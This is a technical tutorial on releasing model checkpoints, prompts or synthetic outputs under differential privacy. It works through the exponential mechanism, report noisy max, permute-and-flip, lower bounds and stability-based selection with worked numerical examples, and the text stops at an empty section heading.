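# Choosing which model checkpoint, prompt or generated output to release under differential privacy

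## How the choice of a model can reveal who was in the data

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result published from personal records. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It is often used to publish numbers, such as census counts. Private selection applies the same standard to choosing which of several options did best on the private records.

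Developers of machine-learning models routinely choose among candidates. A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at different points in training. Someone who builds a service on a language model tries several prompts, and someone who makes synthetic data generates more texts or images than they need and keeps the good ones. In each case there are m candidates, and if private records determine which candidate is released, that choice is a computation on those records like any other.

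Suppose a developer has m = 100 checkpoints of a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The developer also has n = 10,000 private validation records, each from a different patient and none used in training. Each record is a message with its correct label. The developer scores each checkpoint by the share of records it labels correctly, then releases the one with the highest score. The public sees only that checkpoint, not the records or the scores.

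### How one record can change the winner

Suppose checkpoints 12 and 40 each label 9,100 of 9,999 records correctly, no other checkpoint does as well, and the developer breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered checkpoint. The developer then releases checkpoint 12. If the file also includes the last patient's message, which checkpoint 12 gets wrong and checkpoint 40 gets right, checkpoint 40 leads by 9,101 to 9,100 and the developer releases it instead. Anyone who has the checkpoints and the other 9,999 records can repeat the selection and tell from the released checkpoint whether the last patient's record was in the file.

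Differential privacy allows for even an attacker who has 9,999 of the 10,000 records, because a developer cannot know what has leaked elsewhere. Merely being in a file can be sensitive. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of leaks from the choice of training subsets, gives HIV screening and clinical-trial recruitment as examples. A choice among 100 checkpoints can reveal at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, but it could still reveal whether a given person was in the file, since that is only one bit.

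Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built a small experiment in which the leak comes through a setting of the training procedure. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates two classes of points in the plane with a straight line. For a point x of class y (−1 or 1), the quantity to minimise is

‖w‖² + α · max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}

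where w and b fix the line. The first term favours a wide margin around the line, and the second penalises points that fall on the wrong side or too close. The regularisation weight α sets the balance between them, and the developer has to choose it.

Papernot and Steinke drew 40 training points from two round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1, centred at (7.86, −3.36) for the negative class and (6.42, −9.17) for the positive. They measured training accuracy over a range of α values and found that raising α only lowered accuracy. They then added eight outliers at (7.9, −8.0), all labelled negative, although that point is less than two standard deviations from the positive centre and more than four from the negative one. With the outliers included, accuracy was highest at an α of about 8. Someone who sees only the chosen α can therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data.

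The example is constructed, as Papernot and Steinke say. Eight identical points in a set of 48 are also a sixth of the data, a much bigger change than one patient in 10,000. Still, one published number was enough to reveal whether those points were in the data. The experiment also counts against the common practice of tuning settings with no protection and then training one last time with differential privacy, because the guarantee for that last run does not cover the settings.

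### The definitions

Differential privacy is defined using neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one person's data. Under the add-or-remove convention, one dataset is the other plus a single record, like the patient file above with and without the last patient. Under replace-one, the datasets have the same size and differ in one record. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, warn against comparing guarantees across the two conventions. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with privacy parameter ε under add-or-remove generally has a weaker guarantee of 2ε under replace-one.

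A person may also have several records. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case where each user contributes up to 20 training examples. A guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for one example then becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for one user, which is almost no guarantee. The developer with one record per patient does not have this problem.

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

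Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a checkpoint that is released with probability 10 percent when the last patient is absent can be released with probability at most 27 percent when the patient is present. Always releasing the top scorer fails this test at every ε, because in the tie above the probability of releasing checkpoint 40 jumps from 0 to 1. Any rule that passes and still depends on the records must be random.

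The guarantee is called pure when δ = 0. A positive δ allows a small probability of failure, and the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain why with a worst case in which each record has probability δ of triggering an output that reveals that record. The expected number of people exposed is then δn, which is 0.01 for 10,000 patients and δ = 10⁻⁶.

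The definition also limits the success of membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given record was in the data. If an attacker wrongly identifies a fraction FPR of non-members as members, the fraction of actual members it correctly identifies is at most e^ε · FPR + δ. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to compare real attacks with the theory. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the cap is about 2.7 percent when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the formula exceeds 1, and a companion inequality gives a cap of 99.97 percent, which rules out almost nothing in theory. Real attacks usually fall far short of the cap.

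How much noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it:

Δ = max |q(D) − q(D′)| over all neighbours D and D′.

The number of records that a checkpoint labels correctly has sensitivity 1, so dividing it by a fixed n of 10,000 gives an accuracy with sensitivity 0.0001. For a list of results, the Gaussian mechanism adds Gaussian noise to each entry, scaled to the Euclidean length of the largest change one patient can make to the whole list. One patient can change all 100 accuracies by 0.0001 each, so that length is √100 × 0.0001 = 0.001.

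Two further definitions suit Gaussian noise better. Both rest on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. At order λ > 1 it is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E[(P(Y)/Q(Y))^(λ−1)], with Y drawn from P.

Higher orders give more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. An algorithm M satisfies Rényi differential privacy with parameter ε(λ) at order λ when D_λ(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε(λ) for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a result of sensitivity Δ gives ε(λ) = λΔ²/(2σ²). For one checkpoint's accuracy with σ = 0.001, ε(λ) is 0.005λ, or 0.05 at order 10.

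The Rényi divergence in this example grows in proportion to λ. A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (ρ-zCDP) if D_λ(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρλ for every λ > 1, so the noisy accuracy satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.005. A standard conversion turns ρ-zCDP into (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ρ = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.53.

Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy loss from several computations on the same people's data, including computations that use the output of earlier ones. In its basic form, the ε's and the δ's each add. Rényi losses add at each order, and ρ₁-zCDP followed by ρ₂-zCDP gives (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. Releasing one noisy accuracy satisfies 0.005-zCDP, so releasing all 100 satisfies 0.5-zCDP, which converts to an ε of about 5.8. That is a large privacy loss when the developer only wants to know which checkpoint scored highest.

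If M satisfies one of these definitions, then post-processing preserves the guarantee: f(M(D)) satisfies the definition with the same parameters, for any function f that does not use D again. Once the developer has chosen a checkpoint privately, compressing it, posting it online or answering a million queries with it does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the 10,000 patients. The guarantee does not cover reporting the chosen checkpoint's exact accuracy on the same records, because that computation uses the records again.

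### What a private choice protects

Releasing a privately chosen checkpoint counts as post-processing only if the checkpoints do not depend on the validation records. If the checkpoints depend on other private records, those records need their own privacy guarantee.

In the simplest case, the candidates were made without private data. They might be checkpoints trained on public text, or prompts that the developer wrote without reading any patient's messages. Choosing among them is then the only computation on private records, so the guarantee for that choice covers everything private that could leak. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) used a related task to test whether a guarantee is still necessary when the model itself has had no contact with private data. Private images were used only to pick training images from a public pool of 12.8 million, so the resulting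 model trained only on public images. One of the selection methods scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image and keeps those with the highest scores.

In Wahdany and colleagues' attack on the final model, the attacker first plants a few crafted images in the public pool, each of which should be selected only if one particular private image is present. In a test with 100 private satellite images, the attack identified 21.4 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers checked once that planted images leave a detectable trace in a trained model, then recorded only whether the planted images were selected, rather than training a large model for every trial. On another image set, an attack on the same selection method identified 98.4 percent of members without protection, but only 1.1 percent when noise was added at ε = 10. Random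 guessing would identify 1 percent.

A selection from 12.8 million images can reveal much more information than a choice among 100 checkpoints, so these rates do not apply to the developer above. They do show that a model is not safe merely because its training data were public.

Developers often train the candidates on private data with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient to a maximum length to bound sensitivity and adds Gaussian noise at every step. Composition then adds up the privacy loss across steps. The usual accounting covers the entire sequence of parameter values in a run, so one guarantee for the training records covers all 100 checkpoints of that run. If the validation records come from other people, picking one of these checkpoints is post-processing with respect to the training records. The guarantee for one run does not cover a choice among 100 separate runs, which needs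 its own analysis.

If the same people's data are used for both training and choosing, the privacy losses add up. For example, *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) fine-tunes language models of one and four billion parameters with DP-SGD, generates more synthetic tables than it needs, and chooses which to keep by a noisy vote based on the real data. The vote uses ε = 0.5 out of a total of 2. When the total is only 0.5, the vote uses half of it.

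How much a choice leaks in practice, beyond what the trained model already leaks, is less clear than the formulas suggest. Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers, picking the learning rate and batch size with either the training images themselves or a separate set. They then attacked the final models without access to the chosen settings. Three comparisons, all for models without differential privacy, showed significantly more leakage from tuning on the training images, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pradhan and colleagues caution that failing to find extra leakage does not prove there is none. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similarly that, for DP-SGD, tuning leaked hardly more than a single training run in their most realistic attack setting. However, they also constructed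 an artificial algorithm for which the general worst-case bound is almost exact, so a developer who wants a guarantee for any algorithm and any record cannot rely on the milder results.

Choosing a checkpoint privately protects only the validation records. If the developer trained the checkpoints on private data without DP-SGD or a similar method, the training records remain unprotected. Suppose the developer ignores the scores and picks one of 100 checkpoints at random. This choice is perfectly private for the validation patients, with ε = 0, but if all 100 checkpoints can reproduce some training patient's message word for word, the released one can too. If the validation records were also used for training, the private choice does not protect them either.

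Choosing a checkpoint that performs well does not protect privacy either. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) selects checkpoints by their validation performance on three tasks, and measures memorisation and the extraction of training data only after the checkpoint is final. This is sound design for a study, because the privacy measurements cannot influence the choice. But a developer who skips those measurements could release a checkpoint that has memorised a good deal of its training data without knowing it.

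### Why disjoint groups do not add to each other's cost

The developer in the earlier example trains with DP-SGD on one group of patients and chooses a checkpoint using the records of another. The privacy losses of the two steps are not added together, because each patient's data is used in only one step. A bound on the Rényi divergence shows this. For any two-step computation, the divergence between the overall outputs on D and D′ is at most the divergence of the first step plus the largest possible divergence of the second step, given the same output from the first.

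Suppose training satisfies ρ₁-zCDP and the choice of checkpoint satisfies ρ₂-zCDP. If one training patient is removed, the first term is at most ρ₁λ and the second is zero, because the same validation records score the same checkpoints. If one validation patient is removed instead, the first term is zero and the second is at most ρ₂λ. The whole procedure therefore satisfies zCDP with the larger of ρ₁ and ρ₂. For example, if ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.1, it satisfies 0.5-zCDP.

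*SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general rule that covers overlapping groups. It presents the algorithm behind the detailed race and ethnicity tables of the 2020 US Census, in which one person can belong to as many as nine of the most finely divided groups at a single level of geography, such as the county. If each group's computation satisfies ρ-zCDP and one person's record enters at most z of them, the computations together satisfy zρ-zCDP. The computations draw their noise independently, so the total divergence is the sum of their separate divergences. The divergence is zero for any computation that doesn't use the person's record, which leaves at most z terms, each at most ρλ. For disjoint groups z is 1, so the computations together satisfy ρ-zCDP.

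This reasoning depends on the add-or-remove convention. Under replace-one, a single change can remove a record from the training group and add a different one to the validation group, which changes both computations. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) presents a counterexample with a mechanism that has ε = 0 under replace-one. Publishing the total number of records is one such mechanism, since replacing a record never changes the total. But if the size of each group is published, replacing a record in one group with a record in the other changes both sizes. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how to avoid this by defining neighbours within each group separately, so that replacements never cross groups.

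How the developer splits the file can cause the same problem even under add-or-remove. If the first 10,000 rows go to validation and the rest to training, deleting one validation patient moves the next row from training into validation, so one person's deletion changes both sets. Assigning each patient by a fixed function of their own identifier avoids this. It also keeps all of a patient's records on the same side. A patient with records on both sides incurs privacy loss from both the training and the choice of model.

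## The exponential mechanism and its direct improvements, 2007 to 2021

A developer can protect a number by adding noise to it, but cannot add noise to a choice such as "checkpoint 40". Even when the choice is a number, noise can turn a good choice into a bad one. *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of a song for which every customer would pay up to $0.70. A price of $0.69 earns nearly the maximum revenue, but if noise raises the price to $0.71, the song earns nothing.

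*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) introduced the exponential mechanism as a private way to choose prices in auctions where bidders have little to gain by lying. The mechanism scores every possible answer and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely.

### The rule and its privacy proof

Let q_i(D) be the score of candidate i on the validation records D, and let Δ be the largest sensitivity of any score. The exponential mechanism releases candidate i with probability

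Pr[i] = exp(ε·q_i(D)/(2Δ)) / Σ_j exp(ε·q_j(D)/(2Δ)).

If a checkpoint's score is the number of records it labels correctly, then Δ = 1. At ε = 1, each additional correct label multiplies the checkpoint's weight by e^(1/2), or about 1.65. Checkpoints 12 and 40 were tied until the last patient's record put checkpoint 40 one ahead. If the other 98 checkpoints score far lower, that record now raises the probability of releasing checkpoint 40 only from 50 to 62 percent.

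Moving from D′ to a neighbouring dataset D changes q_i by at most Δ, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The same bound applies to each term in the denominator, and therefore to their sum. In the worst case the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, each by a factor of e^(ε/2), so the probability grows by a factor of e^ε. This holds for every candidate, so the mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy.

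The 2 in the exponent is needed because changing one patient's data can move the numerator and denominator of a checkpoint's selection probability in opposite directions. Adding a patient, however, can only raise each checkpoint's number of correct answers by one or leave it unchanged. With weights exp(ε·q_i), the numerator and denominator then both grow by a factor between 1 and e^ε, so their ratio changes by at most a factor of e^ε. *One-shot DP Top-k mechanisms* (Durfee and Rogers, 2021) uses this to drop the 2 for counts, which halves the error. This works only under the add-or-remove convention, because replacing one patient with another can raise one checkpoint's count and lower another's. With the 2, the guarantee holds under both conventions.

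All of this assumes that one person can change each score only a little. This is easy to ensure when the checkpoints are fixed before anyone reads the validation records. Papernot and Steinke point out that the assumption usually fails for hyperparameters, because one training record can change the whole trained model.

### How much accuracy the choice costs

Let q* be the best score, and call a candidate bad if its score is at most q* − (2Δ/ε)·ln(m/β). Putting that score into the weight formula shows that a bad candidate's weight is at most β/m times the weight of the best candidate. There are fewer than m bad candidates, so together they weigh less than β times the best one. The denominator is at least the best candidate's weight, so the probability of releasing a bad candidate is below β. With probability at least 1 − β, therefore, the loss is less than

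(2Δ/ε)·ln(m/β).

For m = 100, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, this is 2·ln(2,000), or about 15 records. For a million candidates it is about 34. With n = 10,000 validation records, those losses are 0.15 and 0.34 percentage points of accuracy. With only 200 records, the loss from choosing among 100 checkpoints can be 7.6 points, which could easily exceed the difference between a good checkpoint and a mediocre one.

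By comparison, the standard method for publishing all 100 counts under pure differential privacy at ε = 1 adds Laplace (two-sided exponential) noise to each count, with an average magnitude of 100 records.

The loss in records does not depend on n, so the loss in accuracy shrinks as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. For a checkpoint that is right 91 percent of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.29 points with 10,000 records and 2.0 points with 200. The noise from privacy is smaller than this sampling error with 10,000 records but can be several times larger with 200.

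The bound limits the loss in score but gives little information about which checkpoint the mechanism will release. Suppose one checkpoint leads and the other 99 are all five records behind. Each of the 99 has weight e^(−2.5), or 0.082, relative to the leader, so the mechanism releases the leader only 11 percent of the time, but any other checkpoint it releases is only five records worse. If the 99 are 20 records behind, the mechanism releases one of them less than half a percent of the time.

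The sensitivity Δ must cover the most sensitive candidate, so the standard rule adds unnecessary randomness when sensitivities differ. If a developer scores checkpoints by correct answers per dollar of running cost, a checkpoint that costs $1 an hour has sensitivity 1 and one that costs $10 has sensitivity 0.1, but the standard rule uses 1 for both. *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Zadicario and Milo, 2026) addresses this problem when choosing items under a budget by using a 2016 variant by Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith. With probability 1 − β, the variant selects a candidate whose score is at least q_i − (2Δ_i/ε)·ln(m/β) for every candidate i, where Δ_i is the sensitivity of candidate i. If the $10 checkpoint is the best, this cuts the bound on the loss by a factor of ten.

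The exponential mechanism is no longer differentially private if Δ is replaced by smooth sensitivity, the usual choice of a smaller value suited to the dataset at hand. Chaves, Farias and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity*. Their method adds specially chosen noise to the scores instead.

### Adding Gumbel noise and taking the maximum

The exponential mechanism has a second form, which is often easier to program. Add independent noise to each score, then release the name of the candidate with the highest noisy score. This is report noisy max, and it gives exactly the exponential mechanism's probabilities when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale b = 2Δ/ε, for which

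Pr[noise ≤ x] = exp(−e^(−x/b)).

To see why, write w_j = exp(q_j/b) for the weight of candidate j and S for the sum of all the weights. Candidate i wins with noisy score u if its own noisy score is u and all the others are lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

(1/b)·w_i·e^(−u/b)·exp(−S·e^(−u/b)).

Integrating over u, with the substitution v = e^(−u/b), leaves ∫₀^∞ w_i·e^(−Sv) dv = w_i/S, which is the exponential mechanism's probability.

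At ε = 1, the Gumbel noise added to each checkpoint's count has a standard deviation of about 2.6 records, whether there are 100 checkpoints or a million. Adding candidates increases the loss only because the maximum of more noise values tends to be larger. The noisy scores must stay secret because the privacy proof covers only the release of the winner's name. Later methods replace the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise, which changes both the proof and the guarantee.

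The Gumbel form also makes it easier to choose a shortlist. To keep the best three checkpoints, a developer could run the exponential mechanism three times, removing each winner before the next run. Durfee and Rogers show that adding Gumbel noise once and taking the three highest noisy scores, in order, gives exactly the same distribution. The privacy loss is still that of three runs.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot calculate these formulas exactly. A weight such as exp(9,100/2) is too large to represent, and rounding can leak information. In *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019), Christina Ilvento showed that attacks on straightforward implementations can distinguish two neighbouring datasets with high probability. The remedy is to use powers of 2 instead of e, so that the program can calculate the probabilities exactly.

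### Permute-and-flip

McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, found a rule with the same privacy guarantee and a smaller error. It first finds the best score q* and then goes through the candidates in random order. For each candidate i it flips a coin that lands heads with probability

p_i = exp(ε·(q_i − q*)/(2Δ)),

and it releases the first candidate whose coin lands heads. The best candidate's coin always lands heads, so the procedure always ends with a release.

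In the earlier example of checkpoints 12 and 40, with 40 ahead by one record and ε = 1, permute-and-flip releases checkpoint 12 only if it comes first in the random order (probability 0.5) and its coin then lands heads (probability 0.61). It therefore releases checkpoint 40 about 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the exponential mechanism.

Both the exponential mechanism and permute-and-flip can be run by drawing candidates at random and flipping a coin, with the same bias in both mechanisms, to accept or reject each one. The exponential mechanism returns a rejected candidate to the pool, where it may be drawn again, while permute-and-flip discards it. McKenna and Sheldon proved that, for any list of scores, permute-and-flip has an expected loss no larger than the exponential mechanism's and, for any t, is no more likely to lose t or more.

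A comparison after the first rejection shows why. Fix t, and call a candidate bad if it is at least t behind the best. Let B and G be the sums of p_i over the bad and the good candidates, and let S = B + G. The exponential mechanism releases a bad candidate with probability B/S. Discarding a bad candidate r lowers this probability by p_r·G/(S(S − p_r)), and discarding a good one raises it by p_r·B/(S(S − p_r)). The coin rejects r with probability 1 − p_r, so the average change has the same sign as

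B·Σ_good p_r·h_r − G·Σ_bad p_r·h_r, where h_r = (1 − p_r)/(S − p_r).

The best candidate has p = 1, so S is at least 1, which means h_r never increases as p_r rises. Good candidates have higher p_r than bad ones. If h is the largest h_r among the good candidates, the first term is at most BGh and the second is at least GBh, so the difference is never positive. The same comparison applies after every later rejection.

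The gain from permute-and-flip depends on the scores. Suppose one of 100 checkpoints leads and the other 99 are tied behind it, which McKenna and Sheldon show is the worst case for both rules. At ε = 1 and a lead of 10 records, their formulas give an expected loss of 4.0 records for the exponential mechanism and 2.7 for permute-and-flip. At a lead of 20 records, both losses are below a tenth of a record, and permute-and-flip's is half that of the exponential mechanism. The ratio was also close to two in their experiments on real data at useful values of ε. They never saw a ratio above two, but had no proof that one is impossible.

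They also proved that permute-and-flip is Pareto optimal among rules that treat all candidates alike, ignore a constant added to every score, and never make a candidate less likely to be chosen when its score rises. This means no such rule does at least as well as permute-and-flip on every list of scores and better on some.

Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* that permute-and-flip gives the same selection probabilities as an older method, which adds exponential noise with mean 2Δ/ε to each score and takes the maximum. Exponential noise is never negative, so the best candidate's noisy score is at least q*, and the winner's must be too. Candidate i reaches q* with probability exp(−ε·(q* − q_i)/(2Δ)), which equals p_i. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so once a noisy score has passed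 q*, its excess over q* has the same distribution for every candidate. All the candidates that pass are therefore equally likely to have the highest noisy score, just as they are equally likely to come first in a random order.

Laplace noise gives a different private rule, although Smith's lecture notes mistakenly equate it with permute-and-flip. Ding and colleagues also recall from earlier work on noisy max that the developer can publish the gap between the two highest noisy scores with no further privacy loss. The gap gives a rough idea of how close the top candidates were. But publishing the highest noisy score itself increases the privacy loss.

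### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Some dependence on m is unavoidable under pure differential privacy. The argument starts with a file of records on which all m checkpoints tie. For each checkpoint i, a second file adds to the first k patients whose messages only checkpoint i labels correctly, so checkpoint i leads by k records.

On the original file, any method must release at least one of the checkpoints with probability at most 1/m. Adding k patients can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^(εk). To release that checkpoint at least half the time on the file where it leads, the method needs e^(εk)/m ≥ 1/2, or

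k ≥ ln(m/2)/ε.

At ε = 1 this is 3.9 records for 100 checkpoints and 13.1 for a million. On the same files, the exponential mechanism without the factor 2 releases the leader half the time when the lead is 4.6 records for 100 checkpoints or 13.8 for a million, so there is very little room for improvement in this case.

The argument fails when δ is positive, because the method may then release the leader with an extra probability that accumulates over the k steps and can exceed 1/m. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* (Steinke and Ullman, 2017) gives a different proof that covers this case. It considers m candidates that each succeed or fail on every record, and a method with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(nm). If the method's choice has an expected success rate within 0.1 of the best, n must be at least of order log m.

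Their proof bounds the chosen candidate's total advantage from below and above, where the advantage is how much better the candidate does on the n records than it would on the whole population, summed over the records. A candidate that stands out in a sample has usually been lucky, and for suitably random success rates, an accurate method must choose a candidate with a total advantage of order log m. Differential privacy limits each record's contribution to this total to a constant, so n must be at least of order log m.

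Choosing a single winner at this coarse accuracy requires about log m records because of sampling error alone. But Steinke and Ullman's bound also applies when accuracy is measured on the records themselves, where a non-private choice would have no error. They fix ε at 1 and note that general reductions give the dependence on ε and on the accuracy in many cases. The resulting unavoidable loss is of order log(m)/ε records, which matches the exponential mechanism up to a constant.

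### A lower privacy cost for repeated choices

A developer may reuse the same patients' validation data many times, for example to choose a checkpoint from each new training run. The privacy losses add up, but the total for the exponential mechanism is smaller than its ε suggests because it has a property called bounded range, which David Durfee and Ryan Rogers defined in 2019.

For neighbouring datasets D and D′, the privacy loss of an output y is

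Z = ln(Pr[M(D) = y]/Pr[M(D′) = y]).

Pure ε-differential privacy requires the privacy loss Z to lie between −ε and ε, an interval of length 2ε. For the exponential mechanism, the loss of candidate i is (ε/(2Δ))·(q_i(D) − q_i(D′)) plus a term from the two denominators. The first term lies between −ε/2 and ε/2, and the second is the same for every candidate. For any given pair of datasets, Z therefore lies in an interval of length ε, half the length the general definition allows.

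Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, explain how this leads to a smaller zCDP cost, in a simplified version of a proof by Mark Cesar and Rogers. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, states that if Z lies in an interval of length η, then for every s

E[e^(sZ)] ≤ exp(s·E[Z] + s²η²/8).

With y drawn from M(D), E[e^(−Z)] is the sum of the probabilities under D′, which is 1. Setting s = −1 in the lemma then gives E[Z] ≤ η²/8. Substituting this bound back into the lemma with s = λ − 1 bounds the Rényi divergence of order λ by λη²/8, which is the definition of zCDP with ρ = η²/8. The exponential mechanism has η = ε, so it satisfies ε²/8-zCDP. A general pure mechanism has η = 2ε, which gives a weaker guarantee of ε²/2-zCDP, with ρ four times as large.

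The ε²/8 bound does not help with a single choice. At ε = 1 it gives ρ = 0.125, which converts back to ε = 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, worse than the pure guarantee of 1. The gain comes from repeated choices. Fifty choices at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 5 under basic composition. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the general ε²/2 rule lowers the total to 4.0, and the ε²/8 bound lowers it to 1.9.

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out the exact value for the worst-case mechanism with bounded range ε:

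ρ = ε/(e^ε − 1) + ln((e^ε − 1)/ε) − 1.

At ε = 1 this is 0.123, close to the 0.125 that the simpler formula gives. At ε = 8 it is 4.9, while the simpler formula gives 8.

Permute-and-flip does not share this advantage. Durfee and Rogers give an example with two tied candidates, where adding one person raises the second candidate's score by 1. With the factor 2 dropped, as counts allow, the privacy losses of the two outcomes differ by ε + ln(2 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 0.1 this difference is 0.19, nearly twice the exponential mechanism's 0.1, so the same proof gives nearly four times the ρ. For the same ρ, the exponential mechanism can use almost double the ε, which almost halves its error bound. Permute-and-flip is therefore better for one choice under pure differential privacy, while the exponential mechanism is usually better for many small choices with zCDP accounting.

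### When one candidate is clearly ahead

The lower bounds rest on cases where many candidates could plausibly win. If one checkpoint leads by 500 records, no single patient can change the winner, yet the exponential mechanism still gives every other candidate some probability of being chosen. *The Large Margin Mechanism for Differentially Private Maximization* (Chaudhuri, Hsu and Song, 2014) gives an example in which the winner stays the same until half the records change, but the exponential mechanism is likely to choose another candidate unless n is of order log(m)/ε.

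An earlier method tests whether the winner is stable. It adds Laplace noise to the best candidate's lead over the second best, releases the winner if the noisy lead exceeds a threshold, and otherwise reports failure. When scores are counts, adding or removing one patient changes the lead by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough, with a threshold of 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

If two neighbouring datasets have the same winner, the Laplace noise on the lead gives ε-differential privacy. If they have different winners, the lead is at most 1 on both, and the noisy lead exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ. The test therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy and does not depend on m.

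The drawback is that the required lead depends on ln(1/δ) instead of ln m. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 14.1 records, and the test succeeds 95 percent of the time when the lead is 16.4. For 100 checkpoints, the exponential mechanism without the factor 2 reaches 95 percent at a lead of only 7.5, even if all the others are tied for second place. The two methods need the same lead at about a million candidates, which is 1/δ.

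Testing for stability helps when the candidates are combinations. A shop with 10,000 products that wants to find the five most often bought together has about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets to choose from. With that many sets, the exponential mechanism needs a lead of 44 purchases in the worst case, while the stability test still needs about 16. But the test almost always fails when two candidates are close, as checkpoints 12 and 40 were.

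Chaudhuri and colleagues' large margin mechanism allows for several good candidates. It first looks for a small number ℓ such that all candidates outside the top ℓ score far below the best. This search uses the sparse vector technique, which runs a series of noisy threshold tests and stops at the first one that passes. The mechanism then runs the exponential mechanism on the top ℓ alone. The list of those ℓ candidates is not private, since changing one person's data could change which candidate is last on it. But a candidate that far below the best has such a small chance of release that the resulting difference in output probabilities fits within δ.

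If the gap after the top ℓ candidates is large enough, the loss is at most (6/ε)·ln(2ℓ/β) records with probability 1 − β, regardless of the total number of candidates. But the constants are large. For ℓ = 3, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the guarantee requires every candidate outside the top three to be about 529 records behind the best, or 5.3 percentage points when n = 10,000. Even then, the loss can be 29 records, compared with 15 for the plain exponential mechanism with 100 checkpoints.

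Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved that the dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. If ℓ candidates are close to the best and δ is small compared with ε/ℓ, every differentially private method has a loss of about ln(ℓ/2)/ε records at least half the time on some datasets. Checkpoints saved late in the same training run often score almost alike, and then ℓ is not much smaller than m.

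## Choosing among models trained on the private records, 2013 to 2026

Developers often train a model several times on the private records, each time with a different learning rate, batch size or other training setting (a hyperparameter), and want to release the best version.

One training record can change a whole model, so the scores lack the low sensitivity that the exponential mechanism needs. Training with differential privacy does not remove the problem. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) gives an example in which every training run produces either a useless model that scores 0 or a perfect one that scores 1. If the perfect model comes out 51 percent of the time with a certain patient's record in the data and 49 percent of the time without it, the probabilities are close enough for an ε of about 0.04, but adding the record changes the median score from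 0 to 1.

Liu and Talwar therefore dropped the requirement of small sensitivity. They assume only that each training run, together with the score it produces, satisfies differential privacy. Anyone who treats training as a black box needs at least this assumption, because nothing else limits what the released model reveals.

### Why keeping the best of m runs can cost mε

If each of m runs satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, basic composition bounds the privacy loss from releasing the best model by mε. Liu and Talwar constructed a case in which this bound is exact, even though the public sees only one of the m models. Papernot and Steinke give a simpler example.

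In the simpler case, a run has only two possible results, good and poor. At ε = 1, a run has a 73 percent chance of being poor on dataset D and a 27 percent chance on its neighbour D′. A developer who trains ten times and releases the best result releases a poor one only if all ten runs are poor. The probability of this is 4.4 percent on D and 0.0002 percent on D′, a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Anyone who sees a poor result knows that all ten runs were poor, just as if the developer had published them all.

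Such a revealing result can be extremely rare. With 100 runs at ε = 0.1, all are poor with probability about 10⁻²⁸, far below any usual δ. Papernot and Steinke therefore built a second example, in which a run is poor with probability e^(−1/k) on one dataset and e^(−ε₀−1/k) on the other. The best of k runs is poor 37 percent of the time on the first dataset, and when it is, the privacy loss is kε₀. A single run in this example no longer satisfies pure ε₀-differential privacy, but it can still have a reasonable Rényi guarantee at low orders.

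### Early answers, 2013 and 2016

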